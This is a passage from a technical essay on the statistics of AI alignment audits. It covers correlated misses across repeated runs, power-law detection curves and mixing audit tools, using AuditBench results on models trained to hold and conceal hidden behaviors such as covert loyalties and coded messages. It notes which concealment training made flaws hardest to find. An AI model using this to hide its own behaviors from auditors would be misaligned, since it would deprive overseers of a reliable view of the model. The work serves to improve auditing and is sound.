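The calculation so far allows for joint failure, but the team then multiplied the chance of silence by 0.23 for each ship's track within range of a location. For a location near two tracks, this gives about a 5% chance of silence. But the team estimated a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, and a dead beacon is silent however many ships pass, so the chance of silence should be at least 16%. Auditors make the same mistake if they multiply the failure probabilities of ten runs that all depend on one prompt that may not work.

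The team doubted the beacons and drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck within a week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. The second map had given that area a high probability. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it still produced no signal.

Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated a joint distribution for the wreck's location and whether the beacons had failed. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would have yielded a probability that the beacons had failed. An auditor can likewise treat whether the prompt works as a single unknown shared by the whole batch. Each run that finds nothing then raises both the probability that the behavior is absent or hard to find and the probability that the prompt is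 faulty.

### Measuring correlation with repeated runs

To estimate the correlation, researchers make several runs on each of many targets and compare two variances. The between-target variance describes how much p differs from one target to another. The within-target variance describes how much the outcomes vary on the same target. The intraclass correlation is

ρ = between-target variance / (between-target variance + within-target variance)

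Researchers can't observe p directly, only the fraction of runs that succeed on each target. Chance makes these fractions vary more than p does. To estimate the variance of p from T runs per target, researchers should therefore subtract the within-target variance divided by T from the variance of the fractions. Otherwise, the estimate will be too high when T is small.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question 64 times on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, and on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. Their formula leaves out the correction. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, their estimate falls from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, roughly the drop this bias would produce.

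With 64 runs the bias is small, and the estimates range from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. If audits resemble these tasks, the 0.3 in the example above is at the optimistic end. But the 0.30 estimate comes from only 26 questions, which GPT-4o answered correctly 6.6% of the time.

Repeated runs of programming agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If its attempts were independent, each with that chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time, but the agent solved only 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. A beta-binomial model reproduces this figure with a correlation of about 0.62. It also predicts that the agent would solve 17.7%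 of the tasks on all five attempts, which is fairly close to the actual 15.5%, whereas independence would predict about 0.5%.

The attempts failed together even though they were not copies of each other. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Runs with different wording and actions can still fail in the same way, so an auditor shouldn't take varied transcripts as evidence that the runs are independent.

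Other data from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also suggest strong correlation. One model made ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks, and it always succeeded or always failed on 59% of them. On a benchmark with 17 models, about 70% of the variance in outcomes lay between combinations of model and task. Some of that variance reflects differences between the models, not only task difficulty. But tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for another. When two models attempted the same 500 tasks, their success rates per task had a correlation of 0.86.

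The meaning of an intraclass correlation depends on how researchers group the runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 46.1%, but it groups runs by the agent's configuration, such as its time limit and the information it received. That correlation indicates how far one run can be trusted to compare configurations, but not how often runs with the same configuration would miss the same behavior.

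AuditBench's repeated runs could be used to estimate the correlation between runs in audits, although 14 behaviors are few for measuring how widely difficulty varies. The estimate also depends on which behaviors the researchers planted. If they were all equally hard to find, the correlation could be near zero even if the flaws in real models vary widely in difficulty. Researchers should therefore publish the success rate for each behavior along with the correlation, so that auditors can recalculate it for other mixes of easy and hard behaviors.

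### When averages choose the wrong depth

Variation in difficulty can also reverse the choice between shallow and deep runs. An auditor who repeats the run with the highest -ln(1 - p)/c can choose the wrong run if p is an average.

Suppose half of the possible behaviors are easy to find and the other half are hard. A shallow run finds an easy behavior 20% of the time, and a deep run finds it 50% of the time. A shallow run never finds a hard behavior, but a deep run finds one 15% of the time. The budget covers either 16 shallow runs or four deep ones.

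On average, a shallow run succeeds 10% of the time and a deep run 32.5%. If a shallow run uses one unit of the budget, the rule gives 0.105 for shallow runs and 0.098 for deep ones, so the auditor would choose shallow runs. The last column of the table shows the chance of success calculated from these averages, and the other columns show the actual results.

| Plan | Easy behaviors | Hard behaviors | All behaviors | Calculated from the average p |
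|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 shallow runs | 97% | 0% | 49% | 81% |
| 4 deep runs | 94% | 48% | 71% | 79% |

The shallow runs are slightly better at finding easy behaviors, but most of these runs are redundant. After eight shallow runs, the chance of having found an easy behavior is 83%, and the other eight add only 14 percentage points. The deep runs are 3 points less likely than the shallow runs to find an easy behavior, but 48 points more likely to find a hard one. Combining three deep runs with four shallow ones finds 67% of all behaviors, which is less than four deep runs find.

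The correlation between runs would not have shown the auditor that the shallow runs were the worse choice. It is 0.11 for the shallow runs and 0.14 for the deep ones. The shallow runs do worse, despite their lower correlation, because they cannot find the hard behaviors, which make up half of the possible behaviors. The four deep runs would remain the better choice as long as at least 7% of the possible behaviors were hard.

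## What detection curve should an auditor expect?

How much an auditor would gain from another 48 runs after the first 16 depends on the difficulty distribution, and mostly on how many behaviors have a p close to zero, because the first 16 runs have probably found most of the others. Let M(n) be the share of possible behaviors that n runs all miss. The detection curve for a randomly chosen behavior is 1 - M(n), and it can have three quite different shapes.

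### Fast growth, slow growth and a plateau

If every behavior has the same p, then M(n) = (1 - p)^n, as for a single planted behavior. With p = 0.2, each run finds a fifth of what the earlier runs missed. The detection curve approaches certainty exponentially and passes 95% at the 14th run.

If p varies, the runs tend to find the easy behaviors first, so each new run finds a smaller fraction of what remains. When many behaviors have a p near zero, the curve still approaches 100%, but slowly, and M(n) can fall like a power of n, such as 1/√n. At that rate, the auditor needs four times as many runs to halve the missed share, whether the first batch had ten runs or a thousand.

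If this kind of run cannot detect some share u of the behaviors, M(n) never falls below u, and the detection curve levels off at 1 - u.

The table compares three populations of behaviors, each with an average p of 0.2. In the second population, p follows a beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 2.

| Runs | All behaviors at p = 0.2 | Beta distribution | Half at p = 0.4, half at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
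| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 45% | 44% |
| 16 | 97% | 68% | 50% |
| 64 | 100% | 84% | 50% |

After four runs, the share of behaviors found differs by about one percentage point between the second and third populations. The correlation between runs is also too similar to tell them apart, at 0.29 in one and 0.25 in the other. Yet 60 more runs would nearly double the share found in the second population and add only about 6 points in the third.

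Counting how many runs find each behavior helps a little with four runs per target and much more with 16. With four runs on each of 56 targets, researchers should expect exactly two successes on about seven targets if p follows the beta distribution, and on about ten if half the behaviors are undetectable. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With 16 runs per target, the beta distribution gives exactly one or two successes on 25% of the targets. The other population does so on only 1%, because its behaviors are either fairly easy or impossible to find. Targets where only one or two of 16 runs succeed are therefore the best sign that more runs would help.

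### Why hard behaviors produce a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved how the shape of the curve depends on the hardest cases. Let f(p) be the density of the difficulty distribution, which describes how common each value of p is. If f(p) is close to C × p^(a-1) for small p, where C and a are positive constants, then for large n the missed share is close to a constant times n^(-a). (The paper calls this exponent b, but for a beta distribution it is the parameter that the previous section called a.)

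The proof starts from the average over all behaviors:

M(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 - p)^n f(p) dp

When n is large, (1 - p)^n is tiny unless p is small, so only small values of p matter. For those values, (1 - p)^n is close to e^(-np). Substituting z = np gives

M(n) ≈ C n^(-a) ∫₀^∞ z^(a-1) e^(-z) dz

The integral no longer depends on n. It is the gamma function, Γ(a), so M(n) ≈ C Γ(a) n^(-a).

With n runs, an auditor finds nearly every behavior whose p is well above 1/n and misses nearly every one whose p is well below it. The share missed is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/n. In the beta example, 19% of behaviors have p below 1/64, and 64 runs miss 16%.

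A smaller a means more hard behaviors and a slower curve. If all values of p are equally common, a is 1, and doubling the runs halves the missed share. At a = 0.5, halving the missed share takes four times as many runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the missed share follows a power law only if the density near zero has this form. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a second case to the theorem, in which so few behaviors have a p near zero that the missed share falls faster than any power law. The simplest example is a population with a minimum p. If no behavior has a p below 5%, n runs miss at most 0.95^n of them, which is less than 4% after 64 runs.

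A power law also makes the average number of runs a poor guide to the budget. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (*More Bang for the Buck*, 2026) point out that when a is below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. In the beta example, six runs are enough to find half of the behaviors, but some of the others are so hard that the average is infinite. An auditor who repeats runs until one succeeds could therefore spend the whole budget on a single behavior.

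### The evidence for power laws

Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments. When a model makes repeated, independent attempts at one problem, its chance of failing every time should fall exponentially. Yet two research groups had found that the average over many problems followed a power law. (Strictly, they measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the missed share once that share is small.)

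In one dataset, small open models called Pythia attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to make Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B respond to 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, which is nearly guaranteed when attempts are independent. The distribution of single-attempt success rates is stronger evidence. For the models whose average followed a power law, this distribution had many values near zero, in roughly the form that the theorem requires.

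Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law. All 159 prompts succeeded at least once within the attempt limit, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not that hidden behaviors must have the same distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might produce power laws because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern than a dull one. Neither reason applies to the flaws that ordinary training leaves in a model.

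### Predicting the curve from few attempts

The simplest way to predict a curve is to plot the missed share against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, and extend the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty distribution and calculate the curve from it. 100 attempts at a problem can't distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from one of 0.05%, but the researchers can count the problems with no successes and choose a distribution that puts the right share of problems in that lowest group. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of that from extending a line.

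Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) later got less favorable results in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, which checked predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem on mathematics, programming and harmful prompts. The 2025 estimator consistently underestimated success after many attempts because it put too much weight on very hard problems. Some of the people who proposed the estimator also wrote this paper.

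Extending a line did worse still, and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that early attempts may reveal little about the part of the curve that matters later. Suppose the missed share is really

M(n) = 0.9/n + 0.1/n^0.25

The first term is larger at the start, and the second is larger after about 19 runs. A line drawn through the values at one and eight runs predicts that 1,000 runs will miss 0.3% of behaviors. In fact, they miss 1.9%, about six times as many.

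Kazdan and colleagues recommend fitting a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes on each problem and making more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes. Their predictions were closest to the real results on all three datasets. They caution that a beta distribution may not match the true distribution, and that 10,000 attempts can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

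Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on 164 short programming problems. With that exponent, halving the missed share takes nearly eight times as many attempts. They got the same value in two ways, but both used the same attempts, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the estimation method than for the power law.

Their second method can also distinguish the three curves. An auditor can give every problem one attempt per round, drop each problem once it is solved, and, for each round, divide the number of problems unsolved at the start by the number solved in that round. If all problems are equally hard, this ratio stays constant. Under a beta distribution, it rises in a straight line with slope 1/a. If some problems are impossible, it rises ever more steeply, because the solvable ones run out.

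For the three populations in the table, the ratio starts at 5. In the third round it is 5 if all behaviors are equally hard, 9 under the beta distribution and 9.4 if half are undetectable. By the ninth round, the values are 5, 21 and 151. But the ninth-round ratio would be noisy, because with 56 targets that round would find about one new behavior under the beta distribution and probably none if half are undetectable. Researchers with 16 runs per target can reduce the noise by shuffling the order of the runs many times and averaging the results, as Meir and colleagues did.

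Other work from 2026 casts doubt on a single, permanent power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, and suggests that an apparent switch to exponential growth in earlier data came from the limited number of cases. Any finite list of targets, including AuditBench's 56, has a hardest member. Once only that one is left, the curve must become exponential, or flat if no run can find it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a large share of its cases never succeeded in 100 attempts, and accounts for them by adding a group with zero chance of success to the beta distribution, though some of those cases may be very hard rather than impossible.

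### What AuditBench's success rates imply

All of this evidence comes from tasks other than auditing. AuditBench provides some evidence from audits, because Sheshadri and colleagues made 16 runs on every target. The table uses results from their default agent, which could only chat with the target. The last two columns assume that p equals the observed success rate.

| Behavior | Successful runs | At least one success in 4 runs | At least one success in 16 runs |
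|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 71% | 99% |
| Expresses skepticism about regulating AI (one target) | 1 of 16 | 23% | 64% |
| Average over all targets | 35.5% | 83% | 99.9% |

An auditor who relied on the average p would expect 16 runs to miss one behavior in a thousand. For the target that is skeptical of regulation, the same 16 runs would miss the behavior more than a third of the time. Because p varies among the targets, the true detection curve for AuditBench must lie below the one calculated from the average p.

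The default agent's results suggest that some behaviors are easy to detect and others are very hard. According to the March 2026 blog post, it reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the targets showed them in nearly every reply. It often failed to bring out a hidden loyalty to Russia, the coded messages in synthetic data or the special praise for Anthropic's researchers, which left it with little to base a guess on.

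The first two rows of the table pool four targets each, one for each way of training the behavior and the concealment. Pooling makes little difference for the animal welfare behavior, because even if all four failures occurred on the same target, the agent still found the behavior there in 12 of 16 runs. For the model that defers to users, pooling could hide large differences between targets. If the 17 successes were spread evenly over the four targets, 16 new runs on each would find the behavior about 99% of the time. If 16 of them came from one target and one from another, the average across the four targets would be 41%. An auditor should therefore calculate a curve for each target before averaging.

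### What 16 runs leave uncertain

The 64% estimate for the target that is skeptical of regulation is very uncertain. With one success in 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.2% to 30%. The corresponding interval for the chance that 16 new runs would find the behavior is 2.5% to 99.7%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also picked this target to show how much a tool could help, so its low score may be partly bad luck. But the March blog post, written before the researchers reran their experiments, reports a 0% success rate for the same kind of target. The data error that prompted the rerun did not affect this target. If the agent was also unchanged, it succeeded once in 32 runs, and 16 new runs would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. An auditor could easily mistake such slow growth for a plateau. The behavior looked undetectable after the first 16 runs failed, but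 a run in the next batch found it.

Sixteen failures are in fact compatible with any p up to about 21%. An auditor who treats every target with no successes as undetectable will therefore predict too low a curve. There is a standard way to avoid this for small numbers of runs. If s of the 16 runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is

1 - C(16 - s, k)/C(16, k)

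where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With one success, this is 25% for four runs. Averaging it over all the targets gives an unbiased estimate of the detection curve up to 16 runs, without any assumption about the difficulty distribution. Beyond 16 runs the auditor has to assume a distribution, and should calculate the curve under at least two: one in which the targets with no successes are merely hard, and one in which they are undetectable.

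### How tools and training change the curve

An agent may easily find a behavior in one kind of run that it almost never finds in another. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that has a second model write many prompts, each with the words that the target's reply must start with. The agent with this tool identified the skepticism about regulation in 15 of 16 runs on the same target. One such run is more likely to succeed than 16 runs of the default agent.

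This comparison favors the tool, because the researchers had used that target while developing their tools. A fairer example is a target they had not used, a model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The default agent rarely identified this model's behavior. Another tool had the target write messages as if it were the user, and the target often wrote as a user who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. A plateau in the default agent's curve would therefore reflect the limits of that agent's tools, and could disappear with different ones.

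How a behavior was trained into the model also matters, though the differences were modest for the default agent. The agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on models trained on documents and then by supervised fine-tuning to conceal the behavior, and in about 34% of runs on models trained on conversations with the same concealment training. The overall average was 35.5%, so the models trained with KTO must also average about 34%.

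Across all the tool settings, the gap was much wider. Runs succeeded 51.3% of the time on the first group, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the latter models, no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made it worse.

The best tool had the target continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering in a chat, and it raised the overall success rate to 58%. The rate was 86.6% or 82.6% on models trained on documents, depending on the concealment training, so it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on conversations. If all the targets within each half were equally hard, four runs would find 89% of the behaviors overall and 78% of those in the models trained on conversations. If p were 58% for all 56 targets, four runs would find 97%. The real figures are probably lower than 89% and 78%, because difficulty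 also varies within each half.

An auditor of a new model doesn't know which half its flaws would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about future models and recommend testing tools on many kinds of target. An AuditBench curve is best read as several curves, one for each training method. The auditor should plan for the lowest one unless there is evidence that the flaw is of a kind that is easier to detect.

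### Flaws that earlier audits missed

Another reason to expect a lower curve on a real model is that its developers may have already fixed the flaws that earlier audits found, leaving mostly those that are hard to find.

Meir and colleagues show that if p initially has a beta distribution across problems, with parameters a and b, then after n attempts its distribution across the unsolved problems is beta with parameters a and b + n. The exponent of the power law stays the same, but the average p falls.

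In the beta example, suppose a first audit of 16 runs finds 68% of the possible flaws, and the developers fix those without creating new ones. The average p among the remaining flaws is 2.7%, down from 20%. A second, identical audit would find only about 27% of them. If half of the original flaws had been undetectable by this kind of run, the second audit would find almost nothing.

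## Is it better to vary the runs than to repeat them?

Once an auditor has found the behaviors that one kind of run can detect, more runs of that kind add little. The rest of the budget could go to runs with a different tool, prompt or auditor model. These help only if they find behaviors that the earlier runs miss, and because the budget is fixed, each one replaces a run of the original kind, which may be better on average.

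### When different methods miss different behaviors

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all programmers work in the same way, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in their 1989 paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In their model, teams can use different methods, such as different programming languages, and each method has its own difficulty function.

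In an audit, let θ₁(x) be the chance that a run using method 1 misses behavior x, and θ₂(x) the chance for a run using method 2. If the runs are conditionally independent, both miss x with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x). The average over all behaviors is

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same behaviors tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if behaviors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two runs miss the same behavior less often than independence predicts. Two runs of the same method can't achieve this, because the covariance is replaced by a variance, which is never negative.

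Suppose the possible behaviors fall into two equal groups. Method 1 finds each behavior in the first group 60% of the time and each behavior in the second group 10% of the time, while method 2 does the reverse. Each method then finds a randomly chosen behavior in 35% of runs. Two runs of the same method find it 51.5% of the time, and one run of each method finds it 64% of the time. If the two runs' misses were independent, they would find it 58% of the time.

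Negative covariance may be rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive for the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative for programs from an experiment with planted errors, which the review calls rather contrived.

Varying the method can help even when the covariance is positive. The square (θ₁ - θ₂)² is never negative, so

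E[θ₁θ₂] ≤ (E[θ₁²] + E[θ₂²])/2

The right side is the average of what two runs with method 1 would miss and what two runs with method 2 would miss. An auditor who would otherwise pick one method at random and run it twice therefore does at least as well, on average, by running each method once.

However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mixed pair can still do worse than two runs with the better method, because the other method may fail too often, even if it fails on different cases. They also note that the two methods that are best individually may make a worse pair than two weaker methods that complement each other.

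Littlewood and Miller proved that if one success is enough and the methods are otherwise equal, it is best to use them all as evenly as possible. With five runs and three methods, that means splitting the runs two, two and one rather than three, one and one. Suppose one of three tools finds the behavior in half its runs, the other two never find it, and the auditor doesn't know which tool works. The more even split succeeds 67% of the time and the less even one 62.5%. Using a single tool for all five runs succeeds only 32% of the time, because the auditor probably picked one that never finds the behavior.

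The theorem does not apply when an auditor accepts a suspicion only if two of three runs report it. Littlewood and colleagues note that under this rule, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times.

### What AuditBench's tools add

AuditBench provides some evidence on how much tools differ. The agent could chat with the target in all 13 settings, and in 12 it also had another tool. The table shows the success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for eight of the settings.

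| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

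In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's reply. Steering toward honesty changes the target's internal activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers.

The first three tools helped only when a second model wrote the prompts, 20 or 100 at a time. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, so those were effectively default runs. Software engineers distinguish between letting teams differ and forcing them to differ, for example by assigning them different programming languages. An auditor who wants varied runs may also have to force the variation, because an agent may ignore an extra tool.

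The settings also differ in how much compute they use. AuditBench's token limit doesn't count the target's replies, and a request for 100 prompts can produce 12,800 tokens of them. If a run with the best tool used twice as much compute as a default run, the fair comparison would be with two default runs. Together, those would succeed 58.4% of the time if all targets were equally hard, about the same as the best tool's 58.0%. The true figure is lower because difficulty varies, but some of the tool's lead may come from the extra compute.

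Averages also hide how much the best tool depends on the behavior. On the target that is skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by default, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the target's activations down into recognizable concepts, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. If these rates are accurate, one default run and one oracle run together have an 88% chance of finding the behavior, compared with 64% for 16 default runs.

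Nearly all of that 88% comes from the oracle, which alone would succeed 87.5% of the time. Two runs with the oracle would succeed 98% of the time. An auditor who knew the behavior concerned regulation should therefore repeat the oracle, and would gain nothing from varying the runs.

Varying the runs is useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The agent nearly always identified the model that praises Anthropic's researchers when it used user sampling with a second model writing the prompts, but neither the oracle nor any other tool that reads or alters activations helped. Suppose a target is equally likely to have this behavior or one that the agent nearly always finds with the oracle. Two oracle runs would succeed about 50% of the time, because they would rarely find the praise for researchers. One oracle run and one user sampling run would succeed at least 90% of the time.

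But an auditor could pick that pair only after seeing the benchmark's results. Before an audit, nobody knows which tool fits the flaw, or whether any does. No tool clearly raised the average success rate on the hardest targets, but some may still find behaviors there that the default agent misses. Researchers would have to compare the tools target by target to find out.

### Mixing two kinds of run

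Such a comparison is possible for two behaviors and two kinds of run. Default runs identified the model that defers to users in 17 of 64 attempts and the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64. Runs with summaries of Petri conversations identified the first in 41 of 64 attempts and the second in 37 of 64. The average success rates are almost the same, at 60% and 61%, but the runs with summaries did better on the first behavior and the default runs did better on the second. The table assumes that the behaviors are equally likely and that the four targets with each behavior are equally hard.

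| Runs | Defers to users | Protects animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 default | 46% | 99.6% | 72.8% |
| 2 with Petri | 87% | 82% | 84.6% |
| 1 of each | 74% | 97% | 85.5% |
| 4 default | 71% | over 99.9% | 85.5% |
| 4 with Petri | 98% | 97% | 97.6% |
| 2 of each | 93% | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 3 with Petri, 1 default | 97% | 99.5% | 98.1% |

With two runs, the mixture is best, but only by about one point. The covariance between the two miss rates is slightly negative (-0.01). With four runs, the even split does worse than using Petri every time. One default run finds the animal behavior 94% of the time, so a second adds little there, and default runs are weak on the other behavior. Including one default run among the four is still worthwhile.

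The best mixture beats repeating the better kind of run, but by much less than the uncertainty in success rates based on 64 runs. Mixing has a larger advantage when the auditor doesn't know which kind is better. With two runs, an auditor who picked one kind at random and used it twice would succeed 79% of the time on average, compared with 85.5% for one of each.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviors to illustrate that the methods complement each other, so mixing would probably help less with a typical pair. Over all targets, runs with Petri succeeded less often than default runs, by 30.9% to 35.5%. They also relied on about 318 earlier conversations with each target, which would use up part of the auditor's budget. Pooling four targets, however, again makes repetition look better than it is.

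### Does a different auditor model help?

Every AuditBench run used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the benchmark can't show whether another auditor model would find different behaviors. Studies of other tasks suggest that different language models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models in comparisons between models from different developers.

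Goel and colleagues also had models grade answers without access to the solutions. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An investigator agent might similarly overlook flaws in a target model similar to itself, which would be a reason to use an investigator from another developer.

For detection, however, the auditor needs to know how often all the runs miss a behavior, which is not quite the same as how often they agree on the same wrong answer. If two runs miss the behavior, it makes little difference whether they suspect the same wrong thing or different ones.

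Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the survey formula for correlated answers, the nine were worth about two independent votes, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In an audit one success can be enough, and all nine models were wrong on only 5.1% of the items. Two independent judges with the same average error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5%, and three would all be wrong on about 3.4%, so by this measure the nine did better than two independent judges but worse than three. Some of their successes were probably lucky guesses, since there were only three possible answers.

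Luck helps less when the answer is open-ended, as it is in an audit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. On a set of mathematics problems, the best of 67 models solved 83.6%, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2%. The other 66 models together solved about two thirds of the problems that the best one missed.

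Choosing models from different companies seems to make only a small difference. In Chen's tests of 15 models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true, with the judgments read from the models' internal activations rather than from text. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, pairing across families brought no reduction.

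Gorbett and colleagues explain this with the same covariance formula. The chance that two models both err depends on how often each errs and how correlated their errors are, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, a far larger difference than the average effect of model family.

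These comparisons are between models of the same family and models of different families, but an auditor's usual alternative is to rerun the same model. Repeated samples from one model can be much more alike than samples from different models. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average, though the gain was smaller and not statistically significant on the mathematics problems.

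If two runs each miss a behavior with probability q and their outcomes have correlation ρ, both miss with probability

q² + ρq(1 - q)

AuditBench's default agent has a miss rate of q = 0.645. If Chen's correlations applied to audits, two runs of the same model would succeed 40% of the time, and one run each of two equally good models would succeed 49% of the time. Replacing the second run with one that succeeds 58% of the time, as the best tool setting does, would give at least 58%, even if the first run added nothing. A better tool for the second run would therefore help more than a different but equally good auditor model. Researchers could check whether the correlations apply by running a second auditor model on the same 56 targets and calculating the covariance of the two models' miss rates.

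### Choosing a varied set of runs

With 13 tool settings and several auditor models to choose from, an auditor can't easily compare every combination. A simple alternative is greedy selection, which means choosing one run at a time, always the one that adds most to the chance of detection.

Let w(x) be the probability that the target's behavior is x, and R(x) the chance that all the runs chosen so far miss it. If runs are conditionally independent, adding a run that finds x with probability p(x) raises the chance of detection by

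Σ w(x) R(x) p(x)

where the sum is over all behaviors. The factor R(x) shifts the choice toward behaviors that the earlier runs probably missed. If each kind of run can find only one behavior and all runs cost the same, this is Blackwell's rule for searching separate places.

In the example with Petri, greedy selection takes a Petri run first because its average is slightly higher. It takes a default run second, because that adds 24.5 percentage points and a second Petri run would add 23.7, and then takes two more Petri runs. At every size from one to four runs, the set it has chosen is the best possible.

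Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set of runs. Suppose one tool has a 60% chance of finding each behavior, a second always finds one half of the behaviors and never the other half, and a third does the reverse. With two runs, greedy selection picks the first tool twice, which finds 84% of the behaviors on average. Running the second and third tools once each would find all of them.

There is a limit to how bad the result can be. Let F be the chance of detection with the runs chosen so far, and F* the chance with the best possible set of n runs. Adding that whole best set to the current one would raise the chance to at least F*. Because each run adds less when more runs are already present, at least one run in the best set must add (F* - F)/n or more by itself. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each step removes at least 1/n of the remaining gap. After n steps the gap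 is at most

(1 - 1/n)^n F*

which is always less than F*/e. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance of detection, and at least 75% of it with two runs.

This argument doesn't require independent runs, because a new run can add only cases that all the earlier runs missed. But the auditor has to account for shared prompts and other common causes when calculating what each run adds.

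When runs use different numbers of tokens, the auditor can repeatedly choose the run that adds most per token, but the 63% guarantee no longer holds. For example, a short run that adds little in total but a lot per token could leave too little of the budget for a long run that would nearly always succeed. A standard precaution is to compare the greedy set with the best single run within the budget, and use whichever has the higher chance of detection. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible chance of detection.

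The guarantee also applies only to the behaviors and success rates the auditor puts into the calculation. With 13 settings and 16 runs per target, some tools will look good on a target by luck, and greedy selection will tend to pick them. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where managers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods.

Researchers could test whether a greedy set generalizes to new behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on six behaviors and held out the other eight. Researchers could choose a greedy set using the results on the six, then compare it on the eight with an even spread over the tools, using the same budget for both. If the greedy set did no better, the even spread would be preferable because it requires no estimates of success rates.

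## How are true findings picked out from many runs?

Repeating one kind of run and mixing several both produce many reports, most of them wrong. The probabilities calculated so far mostly assume that the auditor always recognizes a correct report. In practice, identifying one uses part of the budget and can fail.

### From 13% to 42%

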